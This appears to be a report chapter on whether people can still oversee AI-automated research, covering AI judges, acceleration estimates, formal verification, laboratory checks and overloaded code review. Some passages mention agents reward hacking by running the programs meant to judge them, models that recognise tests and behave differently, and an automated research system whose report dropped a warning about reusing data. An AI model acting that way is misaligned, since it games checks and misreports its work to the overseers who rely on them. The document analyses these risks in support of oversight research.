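On Anthropic's most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. A Claude model judged the sessions and counted one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections.

An AI judge may miss the same kinds of error as the agent it is judging, and it has access only to the record of the session. If an agent introduces a subtle bug into training code and nobody notices until the following week, the record will show a satisfied engineer and no corrections, so the judge will have little reason to mark the session as a failure.

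OpenAI's classifier, also an AI system, assesses only tasks whose outcome it can establish. This makes its verdicts more reliable but probably excludes much of the harder research. OpenAI found that success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Anthropic would not count a session as a success if the agent had needed correcting, so the two companies' success rates aren't comparable.

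At Anthropic, as the account of delegation above mentioned, staff have been correcting and taking over from Claude less often for a year. Anthropic treats this as evidence that Claude's code works. But people intervene only when they notice a problem, so the rate has two parts:

intervention rate = share of sessions with an error × share of those errors that the person notices

An engineer may intervene less often because the agent makes fewer errors or because the engineer notices fewer of them. Suppose an agent makes an error in 20 of 100 sessions and the engineer notices 16 of them. A year later, the engineer intervenes in only eight of 100 sessions. If the agent now errs in ten sessions and the engineer notices eight, two errors go unnoticed. If the agent still errs in 20 but a busier or more trusting engineer notices only eight, twelve go unnoticed. The second case would also raise the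 success rate from Anthropic's judge, because the judge can count a session as a success when nobody corrects the error.

Agents have improved. In METR's tests, which don't depend on how closely a user is watching, Claude models in March 2024 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, they could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours. People may also be reading less of the agents' work. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Better agents therefore explain some of the fall in interventions, but the intervention rate doesn't show how much. Finding out would require looking for errors in a random sample of sessions that nobody corrected.

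### Whether the models are improving faster

These figures all describe the work that goes into AI research, whereas METR tried to measure its output. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the team was not unanimous.

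The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old pace. A lasting acceleration fits better when the unreleased models are included.

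METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Taken literally, this means progress would be running at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause.

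Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this material could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions mattered, and wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Anthropic's own figures lend the estimate some support. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

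A doubling sounds modest next to what Anthropic's staff say about their own work. In informal Slack polls in October, in which people voted with emoji, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the two numbers may be compatible. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

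1. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three. Cotra's range for this speed-up in methods is about two to three times.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power doesn't grow any faster, progress in methods rises only with the square root of labour. A two- to threefold gain then requires four to nine times as much labour.
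3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. This brings Cotra's estimate for today to about ten times.

Each step depends on a disputed assumption. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that doubling progress would take about a fivefold speed-up in labour. The same post criticises an earlier statement by Anthropic that a doubling would take about ten times the gain it was then observing, which Redwood Research interprets as a speed-up of roughly 40 times. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that new data may not settle such disagreements, because people with different assumptions about how AI research works can interpret the same data differently.

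The measurements may also become less useful. METR noted in July 2026 that any trend in capabilities lags behind events, since nobody can see an improvement until it exists in a finished model. Models are also approaching full marks on Anthropic's benchmarks, which leaves less room to measure further improvement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

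### The steps that people still lead

The companies agree fairly closely about which work people still do. At OpenAI, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. In the summer of 2026, for example, they paused some training. Anthropic also sees setting direction as work that remains with people, and both accounts are consistent with METR's finding that AI still mainly helps researchers.

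Other steps are more automated than these lists suggest. Researchers at OpenAI now delegate to AI much of the monitoring of training runs and troubleshooting of failed experiments, and people at Anthropic mainly direct and review the coding. For the quarter of Anthropic's research that Claude leads, people make the initial request, provide some supervision, and approve the output. How much control that approval gives them depends on whether they can tell from the output if the work is right.

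## Checking the result without following the work

A person can sometimes tell from the output alone that a piece of work is right. Finding the two prime factors of a number with several hundred digits can take a cluster of computers months, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors together, regardless of who found them or how. If all the work of AI systems were like this, people would only need to check the output.

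### A specification, a search and a check

Factoring has three parts. The specification says that a correct answer is two whole numbers whose product is the given number. The search looks for such an answer, and the check tests whether what it found meets the specification. A person who takes no part in the search can still reject a wrong answer at the end.

However, the number 1 and the given number itself also satisfy the specification above, so a search could return them at once and pass. Multiplying them won't expose the problem, because the product is correct. Someone has to notice that the specification should have required both factors to be greater than 1. Such an omission is easy to notice when the answer is two numbers and much harder when it is a thousand pages long.

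A passed check is a reason to trust a result only as far as the specification asks for what people want and rules out what they don't. The check also has to cover every case, or a fair sample of them, and the system doing the search must not be able to alter it. For this reason, Karpathy's autoresearch keeps the scoring code in a file that the agent may not edit.

### Proofs that a computer can check

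Mathematics comes closest to the factoring example. Mathematicians have traditionally checked proofs by reading them, which can take years. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, and it eventually ran to more than 500 pages. With a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones. Helfgott's theorem passed such a check in November 2026, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on AI and mathematics.

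Translating a proof into Lean used to be slow work for experts. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that a swarm of agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code. By November its agents could do it in 30 hours. Lean's kernel checks the proof, so nobody needs to read the code. But the kernel confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement of the theorem, so someone still needs to read that statement and the definitions it uses.

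Mistakes in a theorem's statement can be subtle. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, which can't be negative. A mathematician thinking of ordinary subtraction may write a condition that means something else in Lean, and the kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the company noze's review of ten AI-generated proofs, explains that such an error causes no visible failure and produces "a theorem that is true and off target". A computer can confirm that a proof has no missing steps or extra assumptions, as it did for these ten, but a person has to judge whether the statement is the intended one.

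On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Comparing them is much less work than reading the proofs. For example, one 199-page paper shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had been unable to exclude them. The formal statement of this result takes nine lines and uses the standard definition of the function from Lean's shared library, which leaves little room for error. A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a blog post about another AI proof, adds that when proofs are easy to produce, it is easier to revise a statement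 and try again.

All three parts are easy to see in OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture. The specification dates from 1991, when Christopher Sogge conjectured that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so focusing is much weaker at a typical moment than at the worst one. In 2019 mathematicians proved the conjecture in two dimensions. OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension, and with it the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to turn so that it points in every direction. According to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese site DoNews, the proof depends on a newly constructed auxiliary equation. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day.

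OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which announced the result on 26 October, calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to work out what the new results mean. The proof was checked a day after OpenAI obtained it, but a week later the effort to understand it had barely started.

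### Verified and understood

A result is verified when it passes its check. To understand it, a person also has to know why it holds, which parts of the argument it depends on, and where else the ideas might apply. Until recently, mathematicians usually got verification and understanding together, because someone had to have the ideas to find the proof.

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to the way AI companies were separating the two. Their declaration, which Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accepts that AI can solve major problems but says that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem was a sign that someone had found new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until a student could learn them from a textbook.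 If companies pursue solutions as a benchmark, a solved problem may no longer be a sign that any person has learned something. In the terms used above, "solve this problem" was an incomplete specification of what the medallists wanted, but this did little harm as long as people were the ones looking for solutions.

Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, declined to sign. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he agrees that people learn a lot from working on a problem, but disputes that understanding is everyone's main goal, since some mathematicians want it mostly because it helps them solve problems. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), that the field already accepts proofs too large for one person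 to absorb. His example is the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry whose proof fills thousands of pages. In late 2026 the startup Axiom Math translated the proof into Lean and found 96 errors, all minor, in 47 published papers.

The precedent supports Nguyen only in part. No single person fully understood the classification, but the people who wrote each part understood that part. When an AI system produces a proof, nobody may understand any of it at first. Kakaes, in an earlier instalment of *Transformation*, describes a proof written with Claude that the six-dimensional sphere has a "complex structure", a question open since 1947. The paper was so badly written that the Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid expected checking it to take a while. A Lean proof of a version of the statement gave mathematicians confidence that it was correct,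 but Abouzaid said the effort to digest the argument had "just begun". One mathematician has already written a clearer account. People can come to understand a proof this way if enough of them think it worth the time.

How much it matters that people don't understand a proof depends on how they use the result. An engineer who only needs to know that a formula is correct can rely on the verified statement, but someone deciding what to study next needs the ideas behind it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's results could do many new things with them, some of practical value. People could also leave that task to AI models, as Aaronson notes, but they would then be letting AI choose the direction of research as well as write the proofs.

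### Checking a chip design

Chip designers have also long used formal proof. They describe a circuit in a language such as Verilog, which looks like program code. Software converts the description into logic gates and a layout, and a factory makes the chip. Correcting an error after manufacture can take months and cost millions of dollars, so engineers do most of their checking beforehand.

Engineers start by simulating the circuit design, which means running it on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the right answers. Simulation can cover every case only when the circuit is small. A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 pairs of inputs, which a computer can try in a moment. With 64-bit numbers there are 2^128 pairs, and trying a billion a second would take about 10^22 years. In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor turned out to divide some numbers wrongly because a lookup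 table was missing a few entries. Intel estimated that the fault affected about one in nine billion random divisions, so ordinary testing was unlikely to find it. The company set aside $475 million to deal with the consequences.

Formal verification proves a statement about all inputs at once, for example that a new circuit always gives the same output as the old one. This suits AI-driven design well, because an AI system can rearrange a circuit in any way as long as a proof then shows that its function is the same. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a case from the design of Google's AI chips. In the AlphaEvolve system, language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. The researchers gave the system the Verilog code for an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already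 heavily optimised, and asked it to reduce area and power without changing the function. It removed some unnecessary bits. The chip's designers confirmed that the new version was correct, and Google adopted it for an upcoming chip.

It was a small change, and Novikov and colleagues say that tools used later in the design process found the same saving independently. But it illustrates how such a proof depends on assumptions about a circuit's inputs. Suppose a circuit receives numbers that never exceed 100. Seven bits can represent everything up to 127, so a proof can show that removing an eighth bit changes nothing for inputs from 0 to 100. If engineers later reuse the circuit in a chip that sends it the number 150, it will lose the top bit and read 22, even though the proof is still valid for the original inputs.

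A specification can also omit a whole kind of behaviour. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a weakness in most modern processors. The affected chips computed the right answers, but the time they took could reveal secret data such as passwords. Proving the outputs correct could not have exposed this weakness, because such a proof does not cover timing.

Some faults appear only in the finished object. Manufactured chips differ slightly from one another, and heat and voltage affect how fast signals travel. Engineers model these effects in advance, then measure the fabricated chips under a range of conditions.

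### Thompson's circuit

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex ran a search directly on a physical chip whose internal connections a computer could rewrite. The goal was a circuit that could tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by giving a high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other.

The search copied natural selection. A computer generated 50 random configurations, loaded each onto the chip, played the tones and scored how much the output voltage differed between them. It then combined and randomly altered the better configurations to make the next generation of 50. Thompson gave the search only a 100-cell corner of the chip and no clock signal, which designers would normally use to measure time. After about 5,000 generations, one circuit separated the tones perfectly.

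Thompson could not fully explain how the circuit distinguished the tones. Its cells reacted many thousands of times faster than the tones oscillated, so the circuit somehow produced slow behaviour from fast parts. Most of the cells were irrelevant, but the circuit got worse when he held a few others constant, even though they had no wired path to the output. They may have influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects, which a designer working with logic gates would try to avoid.

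The test measured only whether the circuit separated the two tones in one corner of one chip, at the temperatures in that laboratory. When Thompson loaded the same configuration into another area of the chip, it performed worse. It also became unreliable outside a range of about ten degrees Celsius. Candidates lost no points for these weaknesses, so the search did not select against them. Thompson and a colleague later tested candidates on several chips under different conditions and evolved more robust circuits, which fixed the faults they knew about. A designer who understands why a circuit works can also predict what would break it, including conditions that nobody has tested.

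### Experiments in the laboratory

Laboratory work is harder to check from the result alone, because the specification also covers how the experiment is done. An accurate measurement doesn't show whether the equipment got dangerously hot, and a correct analysis doesn't show whether the agent read confidential patient records to produce it.

For *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026, the non-profit research institute Ai2 interviewed 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences about what they would need before trusting agents with their own studies. They wanted to check much more than the final answer. If an agent reviews the literature, they need to know which papers it omitted, since it may have retrieved only those that support a favoured hypothesis. If it analyses data, they need to know which methods and files it used and whether someone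 else can reproduce the result. An agent that runs part of a laboratory procedure has to respect limits on temperature and toxic materials. Someone also has to take responsibility for the findings.

EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) notes that the study was exploratory, did not represent the views of scientists in general and did not test any agents. The scientists disagreed about which tasks to hand over to AI. One biologist refused to use it to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist was open to automating routine descriptions of methods and results. Ai2 has proposed tests of how agents work, such as whether they open files without permission, but has not developed them yet.

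The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had already shown how an automatic check can fail. It worked from a list of materials that computer models had predicted. Robots mixed and heated powders, an instrument recorded the product's X-ray pattern, and software analyzed the pattern to check whether the target material had formed. If not, the system tried another recipe. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported success with 41 of 58 targets in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the X-ray patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal. The predictions had assumed that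 each element keeps to its own positions, and the automatic analysis did not consider that elements might share them.

The critics could find this out because the X-ray patterns were available. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) argues that existing ways of verifying experiments do not account for systems that make thousands of decisions without a person, and that scientists need to be able to see what happened. Scientists seem to check more where it matters more. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT. The academics asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise. They may have checked other answers without mentioning it in the chat, so the figure does not measure how much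 went unchecked.

Scientists test hypotheses with experiments, and robots can't always make those faster. A cell culture still takes days to grow. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 600 scientists, who reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

### Why AI research is harder to check

Some AI research has a good specification. If an agent rewrites a program to run faster, engineers can compare the new program's outputs with the old one's. But most of the field judges its work by scores, which leaves room for reward hacking, as when the agents described earlier ran the programs they were supposed to judge.

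A score can also mislead when nobody cheats. Suppose an agent trains 100 versions of a model, all of which would get 70% of questions right in the long run, and tests each on the same 500 questions. By luck alone, scores will typically vary by about two percentage points either way, and the best of the 100 will probably score around 75%. If the agent picks that version and reports its score, it will seem to have found a five-point improvement that doesn't exist. Testing the chosen version on new questions that weren't used to choose it corrects for this.

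A reader of the final report can catch this error only if the report mentions how the agent used the questions. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) had AI auditors check claims from three automated research systems. One system had used the same data to select a model and for the final evaluation, but its report dropped the warning about this, and all three auditors missed the omission. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, asks what agents can do without human judgement and "how would a reviewer know?"

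Other flaws appear only later. A change to a training method can look harmless in a small model but cause problems in a large one. It can also make a model behave badly in situations that come up only after millions of people have started using it. By the time the flaw appears, other work may depend on the change.

Safety has no complete test at all. Lean can check a theorem about every number because mathematicians can define precisely what they mean. Nobody has a comparable definition of "does not deceive people" that covers every conversation and task, so researchers have to test examples. Even a long run of passed tests proves less than it may seem to. If a model fails a fraction *p* of the time, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the tests leave reasonably plausible:

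p ≈ 3/n

After passing 3,000 tests, the model could still fail once in 1,000 uses, which would mean 1,000 failures a day at a million uses a day. This estimate holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both. If a model can recognise a test and behave differently, passing more tests adds little evidence about how it will behave in real use.

### Opaque tools that people already trust

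One could object that people already rely on many things they don't understand, so it is unfair to require them to understand AI-produced work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain and inflammation, and they still don't fully know how general anaesthetics work. Engineers use components whose inner workings they have never studied, because the components have passed demanding tests.

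Understanding how a product works isn't always necessary. Testing the result works well when the product has a fixed, narrow job and the test resembles its use. A drug trial measures outcomes in patients, such as pain or survival, and the pills sold afterwards are the same as those in the trial. A pill also can't detect that it is in a trial. A faster training program or a better arithmetic circuit can meet similar conditions.

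Even in medicine, testing can miss harmful effects. US regulators approved the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, in 1999. Its maker withdrew it in 2004, after a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The withdrawal was possible because doctors could stop prescribing the drug while researchers went on studying its effects.

The comparison is weakest for an AI model that does AI research. Its job is broad, its tests cover only part of what it will do, and developers replace it with a new model within months, so it has little time to build a record like aspirin's. Developers can withdraw a faulty model too, but by then it may have written the training code or the safety tests for its successor, and they would have to check those as well.

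## Human review when output outgrows the reviewers

When no test can show that a piece of work is right, an organisation usually has someone read it before accepting it. Programmers call this code review. It matters for AI research because much of that research is code, including the programs that train models and the tests that score them. Code review puts a human in the loop for the decision to accept a change, but it does little good if the reviewer has no time to understand the change.

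### What a code reviewer does

A programmer who wants to change shared code opens a pull request, a proposal for others to review before it becomes part of the code. The reviewer sees a "diff", a line-by-line comparison of the old and new versions, and comments on particular lines. The programmer replies or revises the code, and the reviewer eventually approves or rejects the change.

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, studied code review at Microsoft. They observed and interviewed 17 developers, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers. The most common main reason programmers gave for reviewing code was to find defects. But only 14% of the comments were about defects, and most of those concerned small errors of logic, such as a case the programmer had forgotten. Comments suggesting improvements,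 such as making the code easier to read, were twice as common as comments about defects.

Bacchelli and Bird attribute this gap to how hard it is to understand a change. A reviewer can spot bad formatting from the diff alone, but to see that a change will break something, they have to know why the author made it, what the surrounding code does and which other parts rely on it. One tester said understanding the code took most of the reviewing time. Of the programmers surveyed, 91% needed longer for files they didn't know, and 82% said reviewers who knew the files gave different, usually deeper, feedback. Reviewers who couldn't make sense of a change often went to ask its author.

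### When changes arrive faster than people can read them

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, helps to explain what happens when agents write more code. Let *λ* be the average number of changes that arrive each day, and *μ* the number that the reviewers could finish if they were always busy. The utilisation *ρ* is the share of their capacity in use:

ρ = λ / μ

In the simplest standard model, changes arrive at random, some take much longer to review than others, and all of them join one queue. The average time from submission to finished review is then

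W = 1 / (μ − λ)

If a team can review ten changes a day and eight arrive, a change takes half a day on average to get through review. With nine arrivals it takes a day, and with 9.9 it takes ten days. The wait grows without limit as arrivals approach capacity, because reviewers who run out of work on a quiet day can't save the spare hours for a busy one. Once arrivals exceed capacity, the queue keeps growing.

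AI agents submit more changes, and each change may also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

Suppose a company has ten reviewers who can each read and understand 1,000 lines a day. They cope well with 8,000 lines a day, or 80% of their capacity. Then agents increase the company's output eightfold, as at Anthropic, to 64,000 lines a day. The reviewers can now read at most 10,000, or just under 16%. If the rest wait, the backlog after a five-day week is 270,000 lines, which would take the whole team 27 working days to clear. To get back to 80% utilisation, the company would need 80 reviewers.

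### Waiting, skimming, selecting and handing over

A company that won't hire 70 more reviewers can let changes wait, skim them, read only a selection or hand the reading to AI.

Waiting preserves the quality of review but gives up much of the speed gained from agents. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) quotes 2025 figures from the software analytics company Faros AI, covering more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but their review time rose by 91%. A long wait can also make the review less useful, because the rest of the code keeps changing and a change that worked when the author submitted it may conflict with that code by the time it is merged.

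Skimming keeps the work moving, but reviewers miss more. The ten reviewers would have about 4.5 seconds per line to get through 64,000 lines in an eight-hour day, compared with 36 seconds when there were 8,000. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Among the roughly 300 who compared their reviews with those they did before AI-assisted coding, 47% said they now more often reviewed a change less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 19% said this happened less often. One interviewee said that colleagues in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review".

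Reviewing only some changes works if someone can tell in advance which ones need a person's attention. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) used simple features, such as the size of the change and the types of file, to predict which of 33,707 agent-written pull requests would take the most effort to handle. A team that examined the 20% with the highest predicted effort would catch 69% of the high-effort ones. But a change that takes little effort to handle can still be dangerous, such as a single line that switches off a safety check.

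Meta also selects which parts of a change people should read. Its system, described in *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026), uses a developer's conversation with the agent to infer what they wanted, estimates how far the code departs from that, and picks out the lines that most need scrutiny. If it finds little wrong, the developer can approve the change without a colleague's review. Meta had attributed no defects to these self-reviewed changes since launching the system in spring 2026, but it undid 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. Both rates are low, but one would expect changes that the system judged safe to be undone less often. In a separate test on changes with known problems, the system's top five picks included the location of a real defect only about 10% of the time. The rate for an older AI reviewer was 3%.

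An AI reviewer can read all 64,000 lines, but then people no longer learn about the code by reviewing it. Bodkin and colleagues quote the pseudonymous OpenAI researcher roon, who says staff have no choice but to ask another copy of the model to read the first one's output. Roon recalls that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. AI review doesn't necessarily relieve human reviewers. Of the developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues, 82% had used AI for review, and they reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who hadn't, though this may simply be because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI.

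### Approval without comprehension

A company can require human approval for every change and still have nobody who understands the changes. Its records show who approved each change and when, but not whether the reviewer spent an hour on it or ten seconds. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal when the volume of work keeps exceeding what the reviewers can handle. The reviewer may still take the blame for errors. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people and automated systems share responsibility, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

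In 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Bodkin and colleagues argue that such approval is meaningless if the person giving it doesn't understand the work.

They illustrate this with an invented case. A team uses agents to build a program that runs many training experiments, scores the resulting models and passes the best one to other teams. People have reviewed every pull request, and the team can explain the overall design. Its leader believes the program excludes experiments that stop early, but it actually fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed experiments. An unfinished model could therefore rank first based on results it never produced. The team doesn't know whether this has already happened.

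A hurried reviewer could once rely on the author to understand the code, but that is now less certain. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 49% of respondents said authors were now more often unable to explain a change, and 26% said this happened less often. One developer used to review code less closely when it came from a colleague whose work was usually sound. Now that the colleague may not have read the code, the developer reviews every change as closely as an intern's work.

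Organisations disagree about whether to keep human review. The software company StrongDM tells its agents that humans must not review code, whereas Debian, a volunteer-run operating system project, requires human review of every pull request. StrongDM explicitly chose to give up the protection of human review. A company that requires approval but gives reviewers no time to read the code loses much of the same protection, and its managers may not realise it.

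### Review in open-source AI projects

To see whether people are paying less attention to code, Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Merged pull requests rose from about 54,000 to 162,000 a quarter, partly because more of the repositories were active. The paper also proposes comprehension audits, in which independent auditors question people about the work they are responsible for.

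The researchers identified AI-assisted changes by the traces that some tools leave, such as a line naming Claude as co-author. In the last quarter, 17% of pull requests had such traces. The true share is probably higher, since many tools leave none. The researchers counted a merged change as reviewed if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks. As a rough measure of attention, they counted the comments that people left on specific lines of the reviewed changes, per thousand lines changed.

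| Type of change | Reviewed, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of AI | None detected | 71% | None detected | 1.44 |
| No traces of AI | 77–78% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| From very high-volume accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.80 |

The last row covers 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. The researchers chose them by volume alone and did not check whether the accounts used AI.

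By June 2026, AI-assisted changes received 36% as many comments per thousand lines as changes did in early 2024, when the rate was 3.96, and other changes received 46% as many. No AI-assisted changes were detectable in early 2024, so the 36% figure compares them with older changes of a different kind. It doesn't mean that comments on AI-assisted code fell by 64%.

The review rates are weaker evidence of a decline. Over the nine months, AI-assisted changes were typically about eight percentage points less likely than other changes to receive a review, but this figure weights projects by their number of pull requests. When the researchers weighted projects by their number of regular contributors instead, the gap disappeared, and in June both rates were 78%. A few busy projects that review little of their AI-assisted code could account for the difference. The same reweighting raises the June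 figure for the high-volume accounts from 20% to 44%.

The fall in comments is better supported, and also appears among the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter studied. But the number of comments is only an indirect measure of attention. A reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing to criticise, especially if an AI tool has already corrected the small mistakes. The reviewer may also discuss the change with its author elsewhere.

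The rate also falls when changes get longer, even if reviewers write as many comments on each one. Based on the study's monthly totals, people wrote about 1.45 comments per reviewed change in early 2024 and 1.1 in June 2026, a drop of about a quarter. Over the same period, the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to about 600 for changes without traces of AI and 770 for changes with them. Most of the fall in the rate therefore comes from longer changes. Reviewers would normally have more to say about a longer change, so the figures suggest that they read less closely. But the line counts include automatically generated files, which people seldom need to read.

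Open-source projects may also differ from AI companies, which can require their staff to review each other's work. Bodkin and colleagues found no leading AI company that publishes measures of how well its people understand what agents produce.

### How much automated research people would have to read

If agents took over most AI research, people would have far more than code to read. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates the volume by assuming that a company runs 10,000 agents around the clock and that each produces 1,000 tokens a second:

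10,000 × 1,000 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 10^12 tokens a day

The company also has 1,000 researchers who do nothing but read, at 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week:

1,000 × 250 × 60 × 40 = 6 × 10^8 words a week, or about 10^8 a day

If one token counts as one word, the agents produce about 10,000 times more than the researchers can read. The researchers could cover all of it only if each page they read summarised about 10,000 pages. Lermen projects that the ratio will reach about a million by September 2030 if the world's AI computing capacity keeps doubling every seven months and the number of agents grows with it.

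These assumptions are rough. The speed of 1,000 tokens a second comes from an Nvidia demonstration with one model. Lermen also assumes the company has enough computing power to run the agents' experiments, and that when one agent waits for results, another uses its share of the hardware. The estimate includes everything the agents write as they work, most of which nobody needs to read, just as a manager doesn't read every note an employee makes.

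But even large corrections to these assumptions leave too much to read. If the agents ran at a tenth of the assumed speed and only one token in a hundred mattered, there would still be ten times as much important text as 1,000 people could read. They would also need an AI system to find it.

### Drift across many changes

Even a reviewer who has time to read every diff can miss problems that build up over many changes, because a diff compares the new version of the code only with the one just before it. If fifty changes each move the code slightly further from its intended design, each diff shows a small, reasonable change without showing the combined effect of all fifty.

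In *Beyond the 'Diff'*, Casserini and colleagues (2026) call this gradual departure "agentic entropy". In their example, a web application has a rule that all database requests must go through one dedicated part of the code. A user asks an agent to make the product catalogue load faster by keeping a copy of it in memory. The agent does so, but fills the copy by querying the database directly. The catalogue loads faster and all the tests pass. The diff shows little more than a new query, which looks harmless unless the reviewer remembers the rule.

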